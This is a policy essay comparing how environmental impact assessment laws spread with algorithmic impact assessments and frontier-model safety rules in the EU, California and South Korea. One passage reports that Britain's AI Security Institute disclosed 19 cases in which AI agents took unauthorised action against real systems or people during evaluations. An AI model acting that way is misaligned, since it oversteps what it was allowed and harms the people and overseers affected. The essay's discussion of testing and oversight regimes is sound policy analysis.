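A 1992 survey found EIA requirements in 39 countries, and a 1998 survey found them in 108. Yang counted at least 183 countries and other jurisdictions in 2019, including the EU, Taiwan and Palestine. Some of the increase may reflect more thorough searching. Yang included only binding requirements, which would exclude an EIA equivalent of Uruguay's voluntary guide or New Zealand's toolkit.

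Yang's survey found only six states that clearly had no general EIA requirement: Eritrea, Nauru, Singapore, Somalia, South Sudan and Suriname. Singapore is on that list despite having plenty of engineers and lawyers, and North Korea has had an EIA law since 2005. Having a law therefore seems to be a poor guide to a state's technical capacity, or to whether anyone can safely object to a project. The survey generally did not cover enforcement.

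EIA laws have also lasted. Yang's team found no government that had repealed its EIA requirement entirely, whereas Colorado repealed its requirement for AI impact assessments before it took effect. Governments can still weaken a law without repealing it. UNEP's *Environmental Rule of Law* (2023) found that at least 46 states relaxed or suspended environmental rules or their enforcement in 2020 in response to the pandemic. By 2021, at least 41 had introduced stronger protections, and some did both.

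### Where the copies are weak

UNEP's *Assessing Environmental Impacts* (2018) reviewed EIA laws using examples from a wide range of countries, chosen partly for regional balance and partly because local experts were available to check them. The review is therefore a good guide to the problems specialists worry about, but not to how common each one is.

The first weak point is the rule that decides which projects need an assessment. Some countries require one when a project would have significant effects, as NEPA does, while others list the kinds of project covered. The Democratic Republic of Congo applies EIA only to certain sectors. A developer can also try to keep a project below a threshold. Madrid's city council split a ring-road project into 15 smaller ones, and the EU's top court ruled in 2008 that this could not avoid an assessment if the combined effects were likely to be significant.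 Dividing a project on paper takes no special expertise, so countries poorer than Spain need to guard against it too.

The developer usually pays for the assessment, and UNEP warns that this often biases the report in the project's favour. A consultant who finds that a mine would poison a river may not be hired for the next mine. Government reviewers could catch this bias, but environmental agencies are often short of staff. A hypothetical agency with five reviewers and 1,000 reports a year would have about one working day for each. UNEP adds that many laws give agencies a lot of discretion, which helps them deal with unusual cases but also leads to inconsistent decisions.

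Follow-up is weaker still. A company's promise to treat its waste water protects no one if officials never visit the plant. According to UNEP, newer laws pay more attention to what happens after approval, but people still tend to treat the report as the end product rather than as the binding commitment it should be.

Bradeen, Bookman and Chan (2026), in *Integrating climate considerations into environmental impact assessments*, found a similar gap. They compared the rules in 20 large economies, ten in Latin America and the Caribbean and ten in Asia, relying mainly on reports from local law firms. Seven of the 20 didn't include climate effects in EIA, and monitoring often lacked clear legal requirements. The sample includes wealthy places such as Japan and Singapore. Because the researchers studied rules and lawsuits, their results don't show how good the assessments were.

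Comparable refusal rates across poorer countries are hard to find, and they would be hard to interpret as a test of whether EIA works. If an agency approves 98 of every 100 projects, it may be approving them with little scrutiny, or developers may be dropping their worst ideas before they apply. Yang cites American scholars who think this second effect is among NEPA's most important, and probably impossible to measure.

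InforMEA's *Dramatic growth in laws to protect environment, but widespread failure to enforce* (2019) reports on a UNEP study that found 38 times as many environmental laws as in 1972, and weak enforcement around the world. The study covers all environmental law, so EIA laws may be enforced better or worse than average.

### Brazil: from a law to prosecutors

Brazil put EIA into law in 1981, and its national environment council issued detailed rules in January 1986. The 1988 constitution required impact studies to be public and made public prosecutors responsible for suing, where necessary, to protect the environment. EIA therefore went seven years without this backing, which came with a new constitution after military rule, as Kahn-Freund's theory would suggest.

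The prosecutors have used their new role to bring more than 4,000 environmental cases in the state of São Paulo alone, according to UNEP, whose sources for this date from 2006 and 2012. Many of these cases probably had nothing to do with impact assessments. Because Brazilian courts can be slow and unpredictable, prosecutors also use the threat of a lawsuit to negotiate settlements with polluters. The threat gives a company a reason to correct a problem even if the environment agency has no staff to send.

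EIA was also used for more in Brazil than its designers intended. Yang quotes a 2015 OECD review that found EIA was for a long time the only environmental management tool Brazil used on a large scale. Without other controls, officials have to deal with every problem through individual project approvals.

Offshore oil shows how much still depends on what the assessment covers. Bradeen and colleagues report that burning the fuel can account for 80–95% of a fossil fuel project's total emissions. If an assessment covers only exploration and extraction, officials could answer every question on the form and still miss most of the project's effect on the climate. The Brazilian group Instituto Arayara has gone to court over the auction of oil exploration blocks in the Amazon basin.

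### How weak versions gained force

Other countries took longer than Brazil. Yang notes that Malaysia passed a law allowing EIA in 1974 but made it compulsory only in 1987. Uruguay published its AIA guide in 2020, so at Malaysia's pace AIA would become compulsory there in 2033.

India's main environmental law dates from 1986. By 2011, residents could complain about how officials consulted them, as a case that reached the National Green Tribunal that year shows. Officials had held a project's public hearing in a place that the people affected couldn't easily reach, and hadn't posted a summary of the draft assessment online. A brawl broke out at the hearing, the police stepped in, and the meeting carried on. Yang cites the case as a sign that courts often support public participation more than the bureaucracy does.

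Courts can also enforce assessment requirements sooner, or enforce them in some cases and not others. Kenya's High Court held in 2001, soon after the country passed its environmental framework law, that a project without an assessment went against the principle of sustainable development. Belize's final court of appeal refused in 2004 to overturn the approval of a dam despite errors in the process. Two years later, a Belizean court was willing to order an assessment for a project that officials had already approved.

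Latin American activists now use EIA law to raise climate change, which most of its drafters never considered. Bradeen and colleagues found 57 climate lawsuits over specific projects in the 20 economies they studied, 43 of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. Fossil fuels were the subject of 38, and the rest concerned projects such as airports, highways and data centres. Nearly all (52) relied partly on constitutional rights, such as the right to a healthy environment. These figures count cases filed rather than won, but some decisions have led governments to reconsider a policy even when the activists didn't win outright. The US Supreme Court, meanwhile, has confirmed that an agency need not study effects it has no authority to prevent, and some of the EIA laws copied from the US could end up stronger than the US law on this point.

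Several countries also added a licensing requirement that NEPA lacks. In Liberia and Kenya, a project needs an EIA licence, which the authorities can issue only after an assessment. At least on paper, this goes against the prediction that borrowed rules lose their force. The licence's effectiveness still depends on the agency that issues it.

Lenders can enforce assessments without waiting for courts, because a bank can delay payments as soon as a borrower skips one. But they lose this power when the borrower finds funding elsewhere. As foreign opposition to China's Three Gorges Dam grew, the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank withdrew their support, and China built the dam anyway.

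Yang argues that critics compare weak EIA laws with an ideal system, when the real alternative in many developing countries is no assessment at all. This is a fair point where a judge, prosecutor or lender may later use the law, but it is less convincing for a state like North Korea. It also gives little support to voluntary guides, because the courts in these cases were enforcing a legal duty.

### How far the comparison with software goes

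Both kinds of assessment usually depend on someone who wants the project to go ahead. A developer hires the environmental consultant, and a benefits office typically fills in its own AIA. Splitting a project to avoid assessment, as in Madrid, would work for software too. A supplier could sell the housing-benefit program as two tools, one to score claims and one to order the queue, and describe each as too minor to need an AIA.

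The biggest differences lie in what outsiders can see and what officials can undo.

| | A dam or a mine | The housing-benefit software |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices the harm | Neighbours, who can see it and organise | Claimants, who each see only their own delay |
| How an inspector checks | Visits the site and takes samples | Needs records and access to the program |
| Changes after approval | Usually slow and visible | An update can alter the sorting overnight |
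| Outside money | Often a development bank | Often just the office's own budget |
| Correcting a mistake | Slow and expensive | The office can switch the program off |

Access is the most serious problem for a state with little technical capacity. A villager can bottle water from a polluted river and have a university laboratory test it without the mine's permission. Someone stuck in the slow queue has no similar way to obtain the program's rules. If the software runs on a foreign supplier's servers, even the ministry may not be able to inspect it unless the contract gives it that right, as Canadian contracts must. Copying EIA's inspection powers would not be enough, because a right to enter the office would not give the inspector access to the software.

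Frequent updates also make weak follow-up more harmful. A dam changes little between an environmental agency's five-yearly visits, but a benefits office that assesses its software only once may be running a different program a month later.

In other ways, software is easier to assess. Before launch, the office can run the program on last year's claims and count how many people with irregular earnings end up in the slow queue, whereas an engineer can't test a dam on the river before building it. The office can repeat the test after each update at little cost, if it has access to the program and someone who knows how to test it. If the results are bad, it can return to sorting claims by hand that afternoon and backdate the payments, although a claimant who has already been evicted won't get the flat back.

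## What survived and what was lost across the cases

In several countries, borrowed environmental assessments gained force once a court, prosecutor or bank took them up. Algorithmic assessments are too recent for much of that to have happened, but the table below compares what each government or organisation included in its version. The United States entries cover the federal memorandum for agencies, since Colorado repealed its assessment duty before it took effect. The Brazil entries describe a bill.

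| | Trigger | Risk categories | Scoring and thresholds | Attached duties | Publication | Outside review | Sanction | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Compulsory for software that makes or supports federal decisions about people | Rights, health, economic interests, ecosystems | Points and four levels | Rise with the level | Compulsory | From Level II | Treasury Board measures | 22 published by August 2024, more since |
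| Uruguay | Voluntary; machine learning | Health; little on rights or income | None | None | No duty | None | None | None published |
| Mexico | Voluntary; government AI | Five areas, including effects on people | Four levels, own weights | Tests, reports and explanations at Level IV | Facts about Level IV systems | None | None | None published |
| Chile | Voluntary; software that helps or replaces an official | No list of harms | None | None since contract templates ended in 2023 | Recommended | Optional audits | Only if a contract provides one | Two models evaluated at SUSESO |
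| Brazil (bill) | Compulsory for high-risk uses, public and private | European-style list | List instead of score | Full assessment, with updates | Conclusions | Regulators | Fines, suspension | Not yet law |
| Peru | Compulsory for most public bodies' high-risk uses | European-style list | List instead of score | Fix problems before launch | No duty | None before launch | Referral to the Comptroller General | None published |
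| New Zealand | Voluntary; four screening questions | Open questions, including effects on Māori | Five-by-five grid | None binding | No duty | Promised in the charter | None | None published |
| United States | Compulsory for high-impact AI unless waived | Rights, safety, access to services | One category, no score | Testing, monitoring, training, appeals | Inventory and waivers | Independent review | Agency must stop using the AI | Extensions for 206 of 227 systems in 2024 |
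| UNESCO | Voluntary; mainly AI that governments buy | Seven topics | Grades, no threshold | None | Encouraged | Questions about audits | None | No count |
| Council of Europe | Voluntary; public or private AI | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Users decide | None | Suggested | Suggested | None | Trial in Ukraine, results not public |

### How far the pattern holds

Risk categories survived copying best, and nine of the ten tools have them. Some countries improved on them. Peru, for example, added the order in which people receive social benefits. Uruguay is the main exception because it kept a graded question on health but not on rights, income or ecosystems. All ten tools define the systems they cover, but only Canada, Peru and the United States currently require anyone to assess those systems.

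Points and levels are much rarer. Only Canada and Mexico convert answers into a level with its own duties. The absence of levels isn't always a loss, since Brazil, Peru and the United States decide where heavier duties begin based on the software's purpose. Uruguay and Chile have no method for deciding this.

Enforcement provisions are the rarest part. A tenants' charity could count on finding an assessment of the housing-benefit office's sorting software online only in Canada, or in Brazil if the bill passes. Canada and the United States can penalise an agency or make it stop using the software. In Peru, the most likely consequence is a report to the state auditor.

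The ten cases are not independent tests. Uruguay and Mexico copied Canada, while Brazil and Peru borrowed from the EU. Chile, New Zealand and the United States mostly wrote their own tools, and neither UNESCO nor the Council of Europe has the power to fine a ministry. Among the four clear borrowers, Uruguay dropped every hook, Mexico and Peru dropped most of them, and Brazil kept them in a bill that has been pending for two years. Mexico also kept some duties to explain and report that Canada later weakened. So the cases fit Kahn-Freund's prediction of dilution fairly well, but the sample is very small.

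The evidence of use depends partly on the publication rules. Only Canada makes departments publish their assessments, so it was likely to have the most evidence. Even Canada's record is incomplete, as Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, which says the assessments are meant to be on the government's portal "and some are". Agencies elsewhere may have completed assessments without publishing them. Chile offers a partial check on this possibility, since only four bodies had an assessment or anything similar when its Transparency Council asked.

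### What a survey of 135 countries adds

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on how they govern AI, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. A researcher for each country answered up to 382 questions, and a separate team reviewed the answers. For each of 17 policy areas, including impact assessment, the researchers recorded whether the country had a framework (anything from a law to a strategy), whether it was binding and whether the government had acted on it. Policy makes up 60% of a country's score, civil society activity makes up 10%, and existing data on conditions such as the rule of law and access to information make up the other 30%.

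Most of the percentages are shares of "cases", where a case is one policy area in one country. Peru's decree has binding rules in 13 areas, so it alone accounts for 13 cases.

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework. The figure was 66% in the Global North (the UN's developed economies) and 45% in the Global South (its developing economies). The gap was wider for legally binding instruments, which accounted for 58% of covered cases in the North and 22% in the South.

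They also recorded 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition in 2024, of which 67 were in the North. But the EU's AI Act produced 51 of these across 21 member states. Without it, the North would have 16 gains and the South nine, so much of the recent divergence comes from one law. (The North would still be ahead, since it has far fewer countries.)

The figures for impact assessment are the most relevant to the cases in the table. About 66 of the 135 countries had a framework that covered it, and 38 had at least one government initiative. In South and Central America, eight of 14 countries had a framework and only two had an initiative. In Europe, 28 of 32 countries had a framework and 19 had an initiative. Latin America's many texts and few completed assessments therefore don't seem to result from the choice of countries studied.

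### What the index cannot show

A training course can count as implementation. Among the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had held courses or workshops to carry it out, while 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Elsewhere in the index, these last two figures are 29 and 25. The 55% therefore probably overstates how often a framework changes what an office does.

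Rules counted as binding can also lack penalties or include requirements that don't yet apply. Adams and colleagues praise Peru's decree for the widest binding coverage in the Global South, but the decree contains no fines and took effect almost four months after the period they studied. The first ministries didn't have to complete an impact analysis until September 2026. For EU countries, the researchers accepted the AI Act, along with data protection and digital services law, as binding rules on impact assessment, but no European office will have to complete the AI Act's own fundamental rights assessment before December 2027.

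Chile's purchasing directive is listed among notable "mandates", although the OECD classifies it as non-binding. A researcher answering hundreds of questions about one country could easily make this mistake. It matters here because Chile's version only recommends what the original required.

The overall scores are an even weaker guide to impact assessments. Brazil scores 63.3 out of 100, Chile 61.9 and Uruguay 57.0, all above Canada's 55.1. Even on the government's own use of AI, Uruguay nearly matches Canada (70.3 against 70.8). The scores may still be right, since they cover everything from procurement to AI literacy. But the World Privacy Forum counted 22 published Canadian assessments in 2024, and nobody seems to have found one from Uruguay.

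Adams and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe the index as a measure of publicly verifiable conditions, not of all AI activity in a country. They also note that a government that seriously misuses AI can still score fairly well, because the penalty for documented misuse never exceeds 10% of the score.

### Too little capacity

Chowdhury and Das (2026) argue in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that states are writing rules before they have the institutions to apply them. Both are former civil servants from Bangladesh who now study AI at the University of Melbourne. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers, but the government's main databases can't exchange information. They expect one of the new authorities to start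 with about a dozen officials on loan from another part of government, most with no background in machine learning.

Rwanda is a clear example of the funding problem. The government approved a national AI policy in April 2023, with an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years. As of 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2% of the total, though more money may have arrived since. By April 2026 its Responsible AI Office still hadn't opened, so it couldn't check anyone's assessment.

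Chowdhury and Das conclude that the gap between richer and poorer countries is structural, not a matter of political will. They cite another index, covering 40 countries, in which high-income countries score more than 40 percentage points higher than middle-income ones on their ability to implement regulation.

Limited capacity helps explain why rules go unapplied, but it is a weaker explanation for why they are missing from texts. Bangladesh's policy has many hooks on paper. The Kyrgyz Republic, which is far from rich, adopted a Digital Code in 2025 that lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or court, according to the global index. Copying a hook into a text takes few resources, even for a poor country. If capacity were the main reason hooks go missing, we would expect texts like these to have fewer or weaker ones.

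Wealthy countries with capable institutions can also struggle to make and enforce AI policy. In the global index, New Zealand scores 84 for general conditions such as the rule of law and public services, but only 30 for AI policy. Peru scores lower on general conditions (63) but higher on AI policy (48). Canada had plenty of lawyers and officials when its bill on private-sector AI failed, and *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* attributes the failure to gaps in the bill that led to criticism and delay. Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally designated their AI enforcement bodies, although the deadline was August 2025.

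### Too little power over suppliers

In one of the global index's two forewords, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rejects the capacity explanation. He thinks frameworks in the South stay non-binding because governments must regulate technologies that they depend on and can't replace, not simply because they need help to catch up. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, who wrote the other foreword, also mentions bargaining power, but lists it alongside infrastructure, financing and technical skills.

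Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) similarly argue in *TWAILing AI Governance* that African states have too little leverage to shape AI rules and so must adopt norms that others wrote. (TWAIL stands for Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of thought that sees international law as supporting existing hierarchies.) Investment treaties then make it harder for these states to regulate foreign companies, by protecting investors against rules that would reduce their profits.

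Uruguay and Mexico both put binding duties on platform companies but left their own ministries' impact assessments voluntary. A 2025 Uruguayan law makes digital platforms disclose their automated monitoring and give workers a written explanation of decisions such as suspension. Mexico requires platform companies to make the algorithms that assign work transparent. If pressure from companies and investment treaties were the main reason for the losses, governments would tend to drop duties on companies and keep the ones on their ministries. Dhar cites Uruguay's law as proof that the South doesn't lack legal skill, but it also suggests that a small country can bind powerful companies when its government wants to. An investment treaty also has little bearing on whether a Uruguayan benefits office publishes its own assessment.

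Suppliers' power probably matters most for access to closed software, which a small customer may struggle to get. They can also influence policy earlier. According to Chowdhury and Das, Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy drew on a Google report that recommended using cloud services first, and Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy. That doesn't prove the money changed the text, but a government in this position may be less inclined to demand awkward contract terms.

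### Political choice, and who issues the rule

Governments are much more willing to require openness from others than from themselves. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on AI transparency in 58% of countries, but only 18% had one on disclosing the government's own AI systems, the lowest figure for any policy area. Even in Europe, only ten of 32 countries had one. Listing systems is mostly clerical work, so neither limited government capacity nor powerful suppliers can explain much of the gap.

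Political choice has its own weakness as an explanation because it can account for almost anything after the event. It is most convincing where the record shows that a government turned down an available option. New Zealand told its reviewers not to consider a compulsory charter. Colorado's legislators voted to remove impact assessments, and Brazil's senators removed the preliminary assessment for most systems. In Chile, the Transparency Council's documents show the change from an instruction to a recommendation but not the reason for it. There is no sign that anyone proposed a binding version in Uruguay, so "choice" may be too strong a word there.

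A related explanation is that most countries had no body like Canada's Treasury Board backing the assessment. This fits the table quite well. The strongest sanctions now in force, in Canada and the United States, come from bodies with power over budgets, while Uruguay's guide came from a digital agency and New Zealand's toolkit from a statistics office.

Most of these countries had not decided to give responsibility for the assessments to an office that other ministries have to obey, and that decision is largely political. Nearly every government has such an office in its finance ministry. Uruguay had already made data protection assessments compulsory by decree, so someone there could bind public bodies. Chile's Council had the power to issue general instructions but didn't use it.

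That office doesn't have to control budgets. According to the global index, Colombia's Attorney General's office and ombudsman issued a joint directive in September 2025. It requires public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems, sets stricter transparency rules for high-impact ones and covers impact analysis. The directive came out on the last day of the period Adams and colleagues studied, so their data can't show whether agencies obey it.

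Political choices, including who issues the rule, seem to best explain why publication duties and sanctions are missing. Lack of capacity better explains why some offices never open and some tests never happen, and weak bargaining power better explains why some contracts don't let a ministry inspect what it bought. Training more officials would help with the unopened offices and missing tests, but it wouldn't make a ministry publish anything.

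### Sensible changes and real losses

Some of the differences in the table are improvements. New Zealand's questions about Māori would make little sense in Canada, and Canada's weights did not suit Uruguay. Adams and colleagues accept that countries have different risks, resources and institutions, and that some variation is legitimate. Chowdhury and Das would have poorer states start with two or three sectors and one well-funded regulator. By that standard, choosing a narrower trigger than Canada's could be a good decision if it meant that someone read the assessments.

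One way to tell adaptation from loss is to ask what a part did in the original assessment and whether anything in the new country does the same job. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) can help with the first question, because it divides an assessment process into ten components, ending with harms and redress, so that people can see what a process lacks. The second question requires looking beyond the assessment to the country's other laws.

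Applied to Uruguay's guide and the housing-benefit software, the test gives mixed results:

- **Explanations.** The guide doesn't require them, but claimants can probably ask for the sorting criteria under data protection law. This is a substitute for Canada's duty to explain, and perhaps a better one.
- **Publication.** Anyone can request information about a public body's algorithms, but they have to know or suspect that the software exists. This replaces only part of what Canada's portal does.
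- **Scoring.** Nothing took the place of the Canadian weights, so software that delays rent money gets no more scrutiny than software that books appointments. This is a real loss.

A substitute also has to work in practice. If claimants ask for the criteria and the benefits office ignores them, they lose the right to an explanation as well, whatever the law provides. It also helps if the government gave a reason for the change. Peru tied its exemption for some municipalities to their resources, so a critic can at least ask whether a particular town is too poor to comply.

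A copied assessment should be compared with how the original works in practice, which may be worse than its text suggests. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found that governments often do minimal impact assessments and that the assessments don't achieve their aims. One study in the review found that officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start assessing new regulations late, when much of the policy was already settled. A Uruguayan office that filled in its guide the week before launch would be acting much like ministries in far richer countries. In Canada, however, the office would have to publish the result online, where someone might notice how little work had gone into it.

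## South Korea and other states that have adopted frontier-model rules

A benefits office assessing its own software can ask the staff who use it, but a government evaluating a frontier model usually depends on a foreign company, because American and Chinese developers build most of these models. The government's rules have to specify which models are covered, who gets access to them, which tests to run, who runs them, what happens after a bad result, when companies must report incidents, and what the penalties are. The European Union's law covers all of these points, so it is the most complete law another state could copy.

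### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took a total of more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would reach that total in a little over a day. A company can argue that its model is an exception (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*), and the European Commission can designate models on other grounds.

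The company must then evaluate the model, and it may run the tests itself. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's AI Office can demand information, do its own evaluation, and order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Under the Act's 2024 text, these duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

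The EU AI Act contains little detail on how to test a model. Most of that detail is in a Code of Practice, which covers risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over the model. Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it binds only those that sign it. The July 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone, and no official technical standard for these models exists yet. A country that copied only the Act would therefore require companies to evaluate their models but lack most of the instructions for doing so.

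Other countries might benefit from the European rules without copying them, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. On one view, the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and companies won't want to build a different model for each market. On the other, companies can sell the same model everywhere and give the full risk documentation only to Europeans. Both could be right, since a Peruvian user might get the safer model while the Peruvian government never sees the test results.

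### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

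Under the law, a developer describes its own tests in its framework, and the state can penalise it for not following them. This makes public promises enforceable, but because the law does not prescribe any tests, a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. The law also gives officials no right to examine a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reports that the act uses the same revenue threshold, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

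For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine under California's SB 53 is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $300 million. But California has the advantage that several of the leading developers have their headquarters there. A small country that copied SB 53 might have no developers within its borders to fine.

### How much access serious evaluation takes

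In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track how much AI research the company's models perform.

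These agreements allow much more than sending questions to a finished model. Schwab and colleagues report that, before the agreements, outside testers described their access as inconsistent and said they had days rather than weeks for testing.

Even this access has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR could also disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on what was removed. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even to people who had seen all of it. A foreign ministry can learn METR's conclusions from the report but can't check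 the reasoning behind them.

Testing also needs secure facilities. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Since even an experienced institute had this problem, a new one with a few staff should probably not begin with the most dangerous tests.

### South Korea's number and where it came from

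South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Korean officials described the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That description is fair if it covers only countries, because the EU's duties had begun five months earlier.

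The decree sets the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10²⁶ operations. The science ministry said it had considered technical progress and foreign rules, including the American figure of 10²⁶. President Biden introduced that figure into US policy in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the figure.

Some descriptions of the threshold use the wrong unit. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives it in operations per second, so a legislator who copied that wording would regulate models by computer speed rather than by how much computation was used to train them.

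DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes three conditions for a model to fall under the Korean rules: it must meet a compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology, and carry a risk that could significantly affect safety and fundamental rights. Schwab and colleagues point out that all three must hold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules but not Korea's.

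The risk condition is a little circular, because a company has to assess a high-performance model's risks only if those risks are already significant. The EU avoids this by presuming the risk and leaving the company to argue otherwise.

In January, Korean officials reportedly knew of no Korean or foreign model that met all the conditions. That may have changed, because developers have since released much stronger models. But companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and there appears to be no public list of covered models.

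### What a covered company has to do

Article 32 of the Act requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. A draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts adds detail on risk assessment and incident management. Neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The closest Korean equivalent is a voluntary guideline for financial companies to report incidents to their supervisor.

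Foreign companies without a Korean address must appoint a domestic agent, and the ministry can inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct their conduct. These provisions would be worth copying for a country with no developers of its own, because they give officials a local contact for foreign companies and the power to make those companies change what they do.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys an order. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines can't come before late January 2027. A fine that small would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but an order to suspend its service in a large market might.

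| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Above 10²⁵ operations, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Above 10²⁶; main duties above $500 million in revenue | At least 10²⁶, state-of-the-art technology and significant risk |
| Access for officials | AI Office can demand it | No right to examine the model | Ministry can inspect the company |
| Tests | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Those in the company's own framework | Risk assessment, with no named tests in the Act |
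| Who tests | The company; the AI Office may also test | The company | The company |
| After a bad result | AI Office can restrict or withdraw the model | The company follows its framework | Ministry can order correction or suspension |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None in the Act or decree |
| Maximum fine | 3% of revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | 30 million won |

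ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), written before the government finalised the decree, calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and argues for oversight based on performance. The two extra conditions make the final rule less blunt. Judging models by performance would also require testing them all, and a compute threshold is an easy way to decide which to test first.

### The impact assessment next to it

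The Act has separate rules for "high-impact AI", which depend on how an organisation uses a system. The listed uses include state decisions about eligibility for public services, so the housing-benefit software might qualify. Both sets of duties apply if a system is both high-impact and high-performance.

Operators of high-impact AI must have a plan to protect users, arrange human oversight and document their safety measures, according to Cooley (2026). But they only have to "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights before putting AI into a product or service. A benefits office that skipped the assessment could claim that it had tried but run out of time. The Act does direct state bodies to give priority to products whose suppliers have done an assessment, which may persuade some vendors to do one.

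In January, Korea's binding risk assessment applied to models that the government thought did not yet exist, while its impact assessment for software that already affects people was close to voluntary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the Korean law as following the EU's and Colorado's in a shift toward risk-based regulation. Colorado has since repealed its impact assessment requirement.

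### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Canada and Kenya. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded what each provision required, of whom and with what legal force, and noted when a full search found nothing on a subject. AI models helped extract about 80% of the records, which researchers checked against the original texts. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

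The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of them, or 22%, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Brazil's binding provisions come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules because its AI bill hasn't passed.

Evaluation has even less legal force, since only six of the 136 provisions on it are binding. The most common evaluator is the organisation responsible for the model or system, and most provisions name a kind of test without saying what counts as failing it. Only two documents, the EU's Code and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, mention human uplift testing. This measures how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

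Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute tests models that companies choose to submit and can't require changes to them. The governments of Canada and Japan also test models with the companies' agreement, while Singapore and India publish methods that nobody has to use.

Several of these governments hired testers first and put off imposing legal duties. In much of Latin America, by contrast, governments wrote the forms for algorithmic impact assessments, but little testing followed. Starting with testing may be sensible, since officials who have tested models should write better rules. Delaying the duties also gives developers good reason to cooperate, because a bad result leads to a conversation instead of a legal order. But a company can stop cooperating when the results matter most.

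Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions in their mapping deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world. They also built their categories partly from the EU's own law, and that choice favours the EU. Because they coded legal form, the mapping can understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and Japan uses purchasing rules to make suppliers test generative AI. Some American companies might also obey Japanese guidance, especially if they want government contracts.

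### Does South Korea require developers to test their models?

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. In their detailed findings, however, they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one.

Article 30 is a weak example. As enacted, it mostly provides state support for voluntary verification and certification, and it directs operators of high-impact AI to try to obtain them. Article 32 is a better example because it requires developers of high-performance models to assess and reduce the risks and report the results. Unlike the EU's rules, however, it doesn't expressly require adversarial testing or any other model evaluation.

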